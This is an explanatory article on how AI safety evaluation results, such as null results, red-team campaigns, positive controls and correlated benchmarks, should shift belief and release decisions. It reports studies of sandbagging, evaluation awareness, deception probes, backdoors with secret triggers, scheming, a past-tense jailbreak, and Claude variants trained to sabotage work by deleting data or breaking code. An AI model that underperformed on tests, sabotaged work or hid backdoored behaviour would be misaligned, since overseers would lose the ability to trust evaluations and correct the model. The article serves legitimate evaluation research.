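# How evaluation evidence should bear on belief and deployment decisions for AI systems

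## From a test result to a belief and from a belief to a decision

In AI safety, an evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave, run to inform a judgement about the model. Developers run evaluations during training, before release and sometimes long after it. Outside testers, including government institutes, also run them. The results help developers decide who may use a new model and on what terms. Some current models are capable enough that a bad decision could help a criminal break into a company's network or bring a would-be attacker closer to a biological weapon.

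Every release decision involves two steps, one from a test result to a degree of belief about the model, and one from that belief to an action. Suppose a model fails a hacking test. It may lack the skill, or the testers may have prompted it badly. Even if the company becomes fairly confident that the model lacks the skill, it still has to decide whether that is confident enough for the release it plans. The first step depends on evidence, while the second also depends on the consequences of a mistake and who would bear them.

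### What a developer has to decide

The first decision is whether to continue training the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for halting development at its highest risk tier until safeguards and security caught up.

The next stage is use by the developer's own staff, who often get the most advanced systems first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases. Internal use can still cause harm. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the danger that a model used inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence that people use to judge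 their safety.

A developer may next give access only to a limited group of outsiders, such as vetted security researchers. On September 30, 2026, Google restricted access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, and withheld it from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). General release lets anyone sign up to use the model through an app or an API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call it. The developer still runs the model on its own machines, so it can watch for abuse, close accounts and fix faults. Publishing the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, gives up most of this control, because anyone can copy the weights and strip out the protections, and nobody can recall them.

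The developer can also wait at any of these points, as Anthropic did on November 30, 2026. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company was pausing the general release of new advanced models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported a delay of six weeks, with further delay if the company's progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January.

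Most of these choices come with safeguards, which are measures that reduce harm from a model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, access limits, monitoring, and security against theft. So a developer usually makes a decision about a model with particular users and safeguards, and a belief that justifies one combination may not help justify another.

### What evidence it has

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something when testers give it as much help as they can. A propensity evaluation tests how a model tends to behave when nobody steers it towards a particular result. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. A model's results on the two kinds of evaluation can differ widely. It might write a working computer virus in 9 out of 10 attempts when told to, but insert one in none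 of 1,000 ordinary coding jobs.

Capability tests find a skill more easily than they rule one out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (displaying it successfully). Much of the gap between them depends on elicitation, the work testers do to draw out a model's full ability with prompts, tools and extra training. A model that solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks from a plain prompt might solve 60% once testers give it a terminal and let it retry. A null result, meaning a test in which the harmful ability or behaviour did not appear, therefore needs careful interpretation.

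Weak elicitation can cause a null result, and so can the model's own behavior. A model may deliberately underperform on a test, which is called sandbagging, and researchers have observed this in experiments. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also change how it behaves. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now distinguish test settings from real use more often.

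In red teaming, people or automated systems search for ways to make a model misbehave. They can adapt their attacks to the model being tested, unlike a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. But red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have little access or time, so finding nothing does not show that the risk is low.

An uplift study tests how much a model helps people with a task by comparing participants who have access to the model with participants who don't. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the human factors in such trials are hard to standardise. It cites a study by the research organisation RAND on planning biological attacks, in which differences in participants' expertise affected their success more than access to a language model did.

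Finally, there are records of use, such as logs, user complaints and incident reports. They come closest to what the developer wants to know, but they are available only after people have begun to use the model. They are also patchy. Ziosi and colleagues describe public incident databases as voluntary and poorly connected, and say that developers disclose little about how people use their models.

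### Two reviewers and one test

Degrees of belief are often easier to handle as odds, which compare the probability of a hypothesis with that of its rival. If a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, the odds that it is unsafe are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Prior odds are the odds before considering the new evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

In an invented case, a company wants to release a coding model, and "unsafe" means that a novice could use the model to break into a typical company network. Two reviewers, Ruiz and Okafor, start from prior odds of 1 to 4 that the model is unsafe. In a test, the model then fails all 50 attempts. Both reviewers estimate that a safe model would do this 96% of the time and that an unsafe one would do it 8% of the time, because the testers might have missed the right prompts. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model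 is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe, which here is 8/96, or 1/12. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 1 to 48, or about a 2% chance that the model is unsafe.

So they agree on the belief but still disagree about the release, because they assume different loss ratios. The loss ratio is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from needlessly holding back a safe one, and release is justified when the odds of safety exceed it. The odds are 48 to 1, so Okafor, who puts the ratio at 20, would release the model, while Ruiz, who puts it at 100, would hold it back. Another test could end this dispute only by pushing the shared odds above 100 to 1 or below 20 to 1. Otherwise, they need to discuss who would get hurt and how badly, rather than the prompts.

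Reviewers can also hold different beliefs and make the same decision. Suppose Okafor comes to distrust the test and now thinks that an unsafe model would have failed all 50 attempts 48% of the time. Okafor's likelihood ratio becomes 1/2 and the posterior odds 1 to 8, or about an 11% chance that the model is unsafe, while Ruiz stays at 2%. If someone proposes publishing the weights, which is irreversible, both reviewers put the loss ratio at 1,000 and refuse. If someone proposes a small monitored trial among staff, both put the loss ratio at 2 and accept. Neither decision has to wait until they resolve their disagreement about the model.

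### The two steps in rules and documents

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, separates analysing a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out the Code's commitments for the models with the gravest risks. Under Commitment 3, developers analyse each risk by gathering information, running evaluations, modelling how the harm could come about, estimating the risk, and monitoring the model once it is on the market. Under Commitment 4, they determine whether the risk is acceptable and use that to decide whether to go ahead with developing the model, putting it on the market or using it.

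A developer may repeat these two steps many times for one model, adding safeguards and reassessing whenever the risk looks too high. Developers also sometimes act before they have reached a settled belief. In 2025, several companies' tests had not shown that their new models were dangerous, but the companies could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Because of that uncertainty, they released the models with additional safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues recount.

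Some developers partly decide in advance how test results will affect their decisions. Their policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or a fuller argument for safety. A hypothetical threshold might be met when a model completes 3 of 5 expert-level tasks.

The evidence and the reasoning reach other people in several forms. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report its tests and safeguards. In a risk report, a developer periodically assesses the overall risk from its models and justifies its decisions; Anthropic has committed to one every three to six months. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for use in a stated setting. In a release review, named people examine the evidence and decide whether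 and how to use or release a model.

Readers of these documents need to know whether the writer means absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the whole risk a model poses, and marginal risk is the part it adds to the risk already posed by other available systems. If a model would raise the yearly chance of some attack by 3 percentage points if no other systems were available, but those systems have already raised it by 2.5 points, the model's absolute risk is 3 points and its marginal risk is 0.5 points.

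### Why the link is hard

A test covers far fewer situations than deployment does, so it can easily miss rare failures. If a model fails dangerously once in every million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of finding no failures, but a service that handles 10 million conversations a day will produce about ten a day. Even this calculation understates the risk, because it treats users as a random draw, while attackers search for inputs that work. Some of those inputs are very simple. For example, researchers have bypassed models' safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

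The worst harms are rarer still. In a sketch of what a safety case might contain, Buhl and colleagues set the threshold for unacceptable risk at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Nobody can verify a probability that low by counting events in a test, and the historical record of improbable, very severe harms is thin or empty. Ziosi and colleagues say that developers may need to ask experts for estimates instead, and that the limits of this method for advanced AI remain underexplored.

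Testers therefore measure stand-ins. To judge whether a model could help with a biological attack, for example, they measure whether it supplies relevant information or shortens the planning in a controlled exercise. These measures can be misleading. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

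How strongly a stand-in supports a belief also depends on how much the belief claims. Google DeepMind had argued that a model lacked the abilities it would need for scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while deceiving the people in charge of it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers judged the tests of stealth to give moderate support to a narrower claim. They judged that the same scores gave only weak support to the claim that the model lacked the stealth of a top human in conditions that matter for deployment.

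Better tests would not settle whether to release a model, because that decision also depends on how much risk is acceptable. In American aviation, a public regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas under the EU code each AI developer specifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two companies with the same evidence and the same belief about equally capable models could therefore make opposite decisions, one releasing its model and the other withholding it, while both follow their own criteria.

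## How much a test result should change belief

Ruiz and Okafor estimated how often a safe and an unsafe model would fail all 50 hacking attempts, and multiplied their prior odds by the ratio of the two estimates. Reviewers can often calculate this ratio for a benchmark made of many separate prompts, if they have a failure rate for each hypothesis and assume that each prompt is an independent trial. For rare harms, a clean result should usually change their belief very little.

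### Why clean results weigh less when the harm is rare

Write p_unsafe for the share of prompts on which an unsafe model does something harmful, and p_safe for the smaller share on which a safe model does. A model with failure rate p gets through one prompt cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)^n. So the likelihood ratio of n clean prompts is

[(1 − p_unsafe) / (1 − p_safe)]^n

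Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers cases where a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one. If the unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.5%, each clean prompt (one that produces no failure) multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.99/0.995, and it takes 458 clean prompts in a row to cut those odds tenfold. A reviewer who started at odds of 1 to 4 would end at 1 to 40, so the probability that the model is unsafe would fall from 20% to about 2.4%. If the failure rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the same tenfold cut takes 46,049 clean prompts, and 458 would lower the probability only from 20% to 19.6%.

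For small rates, the ratio is close to e^(−n(p_unsafe − p_safe)), where n(p_unsafe − p_safe) is the number of extra failures expected from the unsafe model. A tenfold shift requires this number to be about 2.3. In the 1% case, 458 prompts should produce 4.6 failures from an unsafe model and 2.3 from a safe one. Zero failures would be surprising from either, but much more surprising from the unsafe one. In the 0.01% case, the expected numbers are 0.05 and 0.02, so zero failures is very likely from either model.

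Kaur reviewed eight public test suites, each with 250 to 2,100 prompts. The widely used AdvBench, with 520 adversarial prompts, is large enough for a clean result to shift the odds tenfold when the unsafe rate is 1%. But a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of passing with no failures, and one that fails on 0.01% has a 95% chance. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 0.0014%. For harms that rare, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

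Showing that a new model is safer than an old one is even harder. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### The rule of three

A developer can also report a clean result without choosing two hypotheses, by giving an upper bound on the failure rate. The usual bound is the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. For a failure rate p and n trials, setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explained this "rule of three" to doctors, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. For zero harms in 520 prompts,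 the exact equation gives an upper bound of 0.57% with 95% confidence.

The bound can be very loose. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of contrast agents, which doctors give patients to make scans clearer. An old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new one has reacted. Under the rule, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one. So the clean record is compatible with the new agent being much safer or much more dangerous than the old one.

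Tighter bounds need far more trials. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on template-based maths problems with an evaluation size of one million, which gave an upper bound of 0.00053% on the failure rate when a model made no errors. Computers can write and mark maths problems at that scale, but an expert may need to read each answer about growing a pathogen.

The 95% describes how often the method would give a correct bound over many uses. It isn't the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below the bound; calculating that would require a prior.

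### One failure against a clean sheet

Whether a single harmful output outweighs the harmless ones depends on how many failures we would expect from an unsafe model. If a model fails once in n prompts, the likelihood ratio is p_unsafe/p_safe times the ratio for n − 1 prompts without a failure. The table shows the factor by which each of Kaur's results for 520 prompts changes the odds, again assuming that a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one.

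| Failure rate if unsafe | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 times towards safe | 6.8 times towards safe |
| 0.5% | 3.7 times towards safe | 1.8 times towards safe |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times towards safe | 1.5 times towards unsafe |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times towards safe | 1.9 times towards unsafe |
| 0.001% | 1.003 times towards safe | 2 times towards unsafe |

Kaur puts the crossing point at a rate of 0.13%. Above that rate, a result with no failures is the stronger evidence. In the top two rows, even a result with one failure is evidence of safety, because an unsafe model would be expected to fail about five times in the first row and two or three times in the second.

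In the lower rows of the table, one failure at most doubles the odds, because under the hypotheses chosen the "safe" model also fails, half as often. That limit doesn't apply when the question is whether the model can do something at all. If a testing procedure wrongly reports a success 2% of the time, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by up to 50, while finding no successes with prompts that rarely draw the ability out hardly changes them. One working exploit is therefore nearly decisive against the claim that a model cannot write exploits, but weak evidence against the claim that it writes them in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

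Failures that researchers deliberately searched for need extra care to interpret. Anthropic's alignment researchers, who searched for striking failures, urge caution about their own frequency estimates because they often tailored the scenarios to the models they were working on. They think how much such a transcript changes beliefs about deployment should depend on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside an audit.

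### How well a test separates safe from unsafe models

The same arithmetic applies to red teaming. Let q1 be the probability that a red-team campaign gets a harmful result from an unsafe model, and q0 the probability that it gets one from a safe model. The likelihood ratio of n failed campaigns is [(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n.

If a team's campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. On a benchmark where unsafe models fail 0.1% of prompts and safe models fail 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much.

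Another team also succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but it succeeds against 85% of safe ones too. One failed campaign by this team divides the odds that a model is unsafe by only 1.5. Five in a row divide them by 7.6, which is still less than one failed campaign by the more selective team. A success by this team is even weaker evidence, multiplying the odds by 1.06, compared with nine for the selective team, because it succeeds against safe models almost as often as unsafe ones.

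Both teams could truthfully advertise an attack success rate of 90% against unsafe models, so readers can't tell from that figure how much to learn from either team's result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) raise a further problem in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, arguing that many published comparisons of attack success rates are between unlike things or rely on poor measurements.

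The same test result can be strong evidence against one kind of sandbagging and weak evidence against another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a statistical check for sandbagging, set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine models. It flagged 10 of 11 runs with targeted underperformance, but only 2 of 11 with uniform underperformance. At these rates, if a model isn't flagged, the odds that it is a targeted sandbagger fall about tenfold, while the odds that it is a uniform one barely change. The samples are small, but the difference between the two detection rates is large.

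A good headline score doesn't guarantee good detection. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested whether a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect when an AI agent had falsified something. The probe scored 0.979 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking of deceptive cases above honest ones. At a setting that raised false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. When the false alarm rate was lowered to 1%, it caught only 18.9%, so the absence of an alarm at that setting is poor evidence of honesty.

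### Positive controls

To estimate q1, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the ability or behaviour in question. Without one, they can't tell whether an empty result is due to the model or the test. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of audits of techniques for steering models, also concludes that nobody can interpret a negative audit until a positive control has passed it.

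An audit can mislead if no one has tested what it can detect. *CleanScore* (2026) tested its audit, which looks for models that do better on the published form of benchmark questions than they should, by planting advantages of known size. With 100 questions, the audit never detected an advantage of ten percentage points or less, and it detected one of twenty points only 4% of the time. Finding nothing with 100 questions should therefore barely change anyone's belief about whether a model has an advantage of twenty points or less.

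Anthropic staff ran a positive control on the company's pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign variants. An automated agent tested all five, and a human auditor then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. The auditor classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The automated agent alone surfaced only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it averaged over thousands of transcripts.

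The audit caught all three saboteurs and correctly cleared both clean models. This is evidence that it works on saboteurs that make no effort to hide, but it doesn't establish a precise catch rate. At 95% confidence, the results are compatible with a true catch rate as low as 37% and a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. Testing more control models would narrow those ranges. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with implanted hidden behaviours for this kind of work, and doesn't count a vague description of the behaviour as a success.

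A control also has to resemble the kind of model the testers are worried about. If the real model recognises tests and the control doesn't, the measured q1 will be too high. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly on this point. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. This disagreement is about the likelihood ratio, so it could arise even if both sides had the same priors.

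Controls can be faulty too. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) describes an audit of AI systems that classify images of skin lesions. One of its controls was supposed to respond to a bluish-white veil over the lesion, but failed in all four trials. The researchers found that the groups of images used to build it differed much more in their blood-vessel patterns than in the veil. They rebuilt the controls with groups that matched on other features, and the audit then passed. If they hadn't checked, they might have blamed the audit for a mistake in the control.

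The other rate, q0, is harder to measure because testers need models they are confident are safe. When they can't estimate it, Kaur suggests using an upper bound, which may give a clean result too little weight.

### Correlated prompts

Benchmarks often consist of many variations on a few dozen templates. A model that handles one variation well will probably handle others from the same template well, so 520 prompts may provide much less information than 520 independent trials. Statisticians approximate this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results on prompts from the same template. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect.

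If prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 3.4, and 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. A result with no failures then lowers the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 2.2, instead of 14. This correction is rough, and Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly when it is large.

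Repeated sampling from the same prompt raises a similar problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each. Kaur points out that these figures give a failure rate per prompt (95% confidence interval 0.33% to 3.09%) but not per response, which is closer to what users experience. In red teaming, the independent unit is the whole campaign, so a hundred messages from an expert, each building on the last, count as one trial.

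Correlation between tests can shrink the effective sample, and it can also reverse the effect of a clean run. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find that when an assessor has some doubt that the tests are independent, a long enough run without failures can lower their confidence that the software is reliable. The longer the run, the more plausible it becomes that the tests were too easy or that the checker missed failures.

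Suppose the reviewer who gives a 20% chance that a model is unsafe, with failure rates of 1% for an unsafe model and 0.5% for a safe one, also gives a 5% chance that the automatic grader is broken and passes everything. After about 330 clean prompts, the probability that the model is unsafe falls to its lowest point, around 8%. By 2,000 prompts it has risen back to 20%, because even a safe model should have failed about ten times by then, and the reviewer is now almost certain that the grader is broken. The reviewer can easily test the grader by giving it some answers that are known to be harmful.

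Salako and Zhao find one exception, which is when the software may be entirely free of faults. A clean run then never undermines confidence, but doubt about independence still limits how high confidence can go. An assessor who starts 70% confident that the software is perfect and 10% confident that its successes are positively correlated can't justify more than about 87.5% confidence from clean tests alone. Nobody has good grounds for such a prior about a large language model.

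Independence matters even more when testers split a long task into stages. Forty failed attempts at a whole task bound the success rate at 8.8%, with 97.5% confidence. If testers instead make ten attempts at each of four stages, each from a prepared starting point, forty failures bound the chance of completing all four in one run at about 0.006%, because the four small probabilities are multiplied. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar decomposition to estimate the probability of rare outputs. Splitting the task this way avoids the enormous samples that rare harms otherwise require.

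But it is reliable only if its assumptions hold. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a test of this form in which two early Gemini models had failed all forty attempts. They calculated how many attempts a deployed agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%: at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but 10 if it keeps its progress. Neither limit would hold if success at every stage had a shared hidden cause. For example, if success depends on whether the agent happens to pick one good strategy at the outset, an agent that succeeds at the first stage will succeed at the rest, so the small probabilities for each stage can no longer be multiplied together.

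### More than two kinds of model

The tenfold shift from 458 clean prompts also depends on the two failure rates the reviewer chose. With the unsafe rate still at 1%, the same prompts would shift the odds a hundredfold if safe models never failed, and by a factor of 1.6 if they failed 0.9% of the time. A developer who quotes a shift in belief should therefore quote both rates and explain where they came from. Kaur's rates are assumptions, since published estimates of harm rates for the most advanced models are sparse.

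Real models also don't fall into two groups with one failure rate each. Some unsafe models would fail often, and a benchmark would catch them quickly. Others might misbehave only in rare circumstances. Suppose a reviewer thinks an unsafe model has a 50% chance of having a backdoor that makes it misbehave only after a secret phrase no tester knows. Even if safe models always pass, a clean benchmark can at most halve the odds that the model is unsafe, however many prompts it has, because backdoored models always pass too. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it expects behaviours of this kind to be especially hard to catch, and it assumes the model may have some rare, undiscovered forms of misbehaviour. Reviewers can handle this by splitting "unsafe" into several hypotheses and asking whether the test could have caught each one.

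### Where the prior comes from

The same Anthropic report states its prior unusually openly. Before citing any tests of Claude Opus 4.6, it argues that models trained by the company's current methods are unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently. Earlier models had been widely used, sometimes in high-stakes work, without showing warning signs of such goals. The training tasks also seemed too narrow to reward seeking power. (Claude Opus 4.5 graded the training environments for this danger on a scale of 0 to 100, and all those it managed to grade scored 18 or lower.) When researchers had deliberately tried to train misaligned models, small changes to the normal process hadn't readily produced consistent or subtle misalignment.

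Anthropic concedes that the argument from earlier models works only if they were trained similarly and were not dramatically less capable. The absence of warning signs in those models is also a null result. If the company's monitoring of them misses the same problems as its tests of the new model, treating the two results as independent would count the same evidence twice.

For dangerous capabilities, the record of earlier models is often a reason for more concern. If three successive models completed 10%, 25% and 45% of a set of hacking tasks, the prior for the fourth should reflect that upward trend, and the lack of harm from the first three is only weak evidence that the fourth is safe.

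The choice of prior matters a great deal when nothing has gone wrong in a test. Winkler and colleagues analyze the same 167 patients using a continuous range of possible rates instead of two hypotheses. Priors that statisticians commonly treat as neutral give upper 95% limits on the risk ranging from almost zero to 1.8%. A prior based on what doctors knew about the old agent gives a limit of 0.11%.

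Caution doesn't always settle such differences, because it isn't always clear which estimate is the cautious one. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false-positive rate, she had a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Using an informed prior instead gave 5.3%. Pessimism about the test had lowered the estimate of the baby's risk. A developer who overstates the false-alarm rate of a misuse monitor would likewise underestimate the chance that an alarm is real. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that combining several such bounds produces a result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level.

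Reviewers who disagree about the prior can still agree about the evidence. If Ruiz starts at 20% and Okafor at 5%, a result that cuts the odds tenfold takes them to 2.4% and 0.5%. The ratio between their odds stays the same, but both probabilities may now be low enough for the same decision. Developers can help by publishing the likelihood ratio as a number, as Kaur proposes, so that readers can apply it to their own priors.

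When the reviewers need a single figure, they can use conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software engineering. They write down only what they agree on. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of being 80% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. An analyst then considers every prior that fits this statement and reports the least favourable posterior. If there are no failures, the worst prior puts 80% of the probability at exactly 1 in 1,000 and the other 20% just above the highest rate the reviewers would accept. If they would accept rates up to 1%, 200 independent prompts without a failure raise the confidence they can justify in the rate being acceptable from 80% to 96%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the worst case moves closer to the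 ordinary Bayesian answer as the reviewers agree on more of the prior.

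## Whether the test measures what the decision depends on

A likelihood ratio can be accurate for a test and still mislead people deciding whether to release a model. Testers observe the model on their own tasks, with their own prompts, for a few days or weeks, but the decision depends on what users and attackers will get it to do after release.

Suppose a model fails a set of hacking tasks, and the company concludes that it can safely offer the model to the public. That conclusion needs four premises:

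1. The testers drew out the model's full ability.
2. The tasks stand for what a real attacker would need.
3. The model behaved in the test as it would in use.
4. The result will still hold when the developer updates the model or users give it new tools.

If any of these is false, the model may be dangerous even though the testers reported every result accurately.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart argued that developers should state assumptions like these openly and justify them as part of a safety case. In a later paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they asked how far testing can support such assumptions. They concluded that a successful test shows that a model has an ability, and that testers could in principle assess the risk of misuse if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. But no amount of testing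 of observed behaviour, they thought, could show that an ability is absent, reliably forecast the abilities of future models, or robustly assess the risk from a model acting on its own. In their review of the field, *Safety by Measurement*, Grey and Segerie (2025) agree that tests can confirm an ability but can't prove its absence. They also describe capability tests as establishing upper bounds, which is consistent with this only if "upper bound" means the best result the testers managed to get.

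### "Cannot", "does not" and "was not seen to"

A null result alone supports only the claim that a model "was not seen to" do something. The British government made such a claim in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, announcing that no models in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. A claim like this can support an easily reversed decision, such as a monitored trial among staff or access for a small group of outsiders.

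A "does not" claim is about how the model tends to behave in use, so supporting it also requires a test that resembles use. Such a claim can support a general release through the developer's own service, to the extent that the risk comes from the model misbehaving during ordinary work. It provides little assurance about how the model will behave when people deliberately push it towards harm.

"Cannot" means that the model lacks the ability no matter how anyone tries to draw it out. A developer needs this claim to justify removing safeguards or publishing the weights on the grounds that the model is too weak to be dangerous. The claim must hold against the most skilled attackers and the tools they will have in later years.

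Developers often release models without a test that measures what the decision depends on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model. Fable is on general release, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, but it kept the wider biology safeguards it had introduced for the previous model. For known weapons, Anthropic found it hard to say whether the model could significantly help someone with basic training, so it assumed the model could and applied safeguards for that risk.

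### How much of the ability testers drew out

GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory bug) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Barnett and Thiergart recount that Project Naptime then gave the model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, without retraining it. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of the overflows on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. Anyone who had taken the first score as the model's ability would have underestimated it by a factor of 14.

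To judge misuse risk, testers need to find more of a model's abilities than attackers will, but not all of them. They start with some advantages, since they can use a version without refusal training or train the model further on dangerous tasks. They lose these advantages if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Finding no dangerous abilities is therefore more reassuring for a model behind an API than for one that anybody can download. It is less reassuring still when the worry is that the model itself might act against its developer, because the model might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out.

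Elicitation is hard even with good access. In Anthropic's biology tests, red teamers generally used an earlier "helpful-only" variant of Mythos 5.1, which lacked the usual safeguards but still occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions much. But it suspects that the variant's scientific weaknesses were somewhat worse than the release version's, and says this modestly reduced its confidence.

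The results also varied by expert. On a scale from 0 to 4, two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0. Either they judged similar help very differently or they got very different help from the same model. Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is error-prone even for researchers who have long used one. If only a few experts have tested a model and found little help, someone more skilled at questioning it might find more.

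### Whether the tasks stand for the threat

Kaur compared two public safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave almost the same figures, 0.19 and 0.055. The benchmarks sample a narrow range of requests, most of them unlike what people usually ask chatbots.

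A benchmark result with no failures limits the failure rate only for prompts like those in the benchmark. Suppose a fifth of a service's traffic is in languages that the benchmark leaves out, and the model answers 5% of those requests harmfully. Then 1% of all requests get harmful answers, even if the model answers a million English test prompts without a failure. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its automated behavioural audit, in which one model probes another in about 4,100 simulated sessions, mostly in English. It also lists limited coverage of very long tasks, work alongside other AI agents, and tasks that are impossible without breaking the rules.

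Kaur's comparison covers only ordinary use. A benchmark of adversarial prompts could differ greatly from everyday traffic and still resemble what attackers type, as its designers intend. Checking this requires a large collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of no public one and thinks the field should build one before enlarging existing benchmarks.

Inaccurate scoring can also make a test a poor measure of the threat. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past the checks companies use to catch dangerous orders. The automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept designs that would not, so the company increasingly doubts that the scores reflect biological viability.

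Tests of knowledge leave a wider gap between what is measured and what the decision depends on. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that include images, experts average 22% and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. That score doesn't by itself show that the model could make a novice competent in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a direct test of that kind of inference. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory, either with help from language models or with the internet alone. About 5% of the language-model group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core set of tasks, and the difference was not significant.

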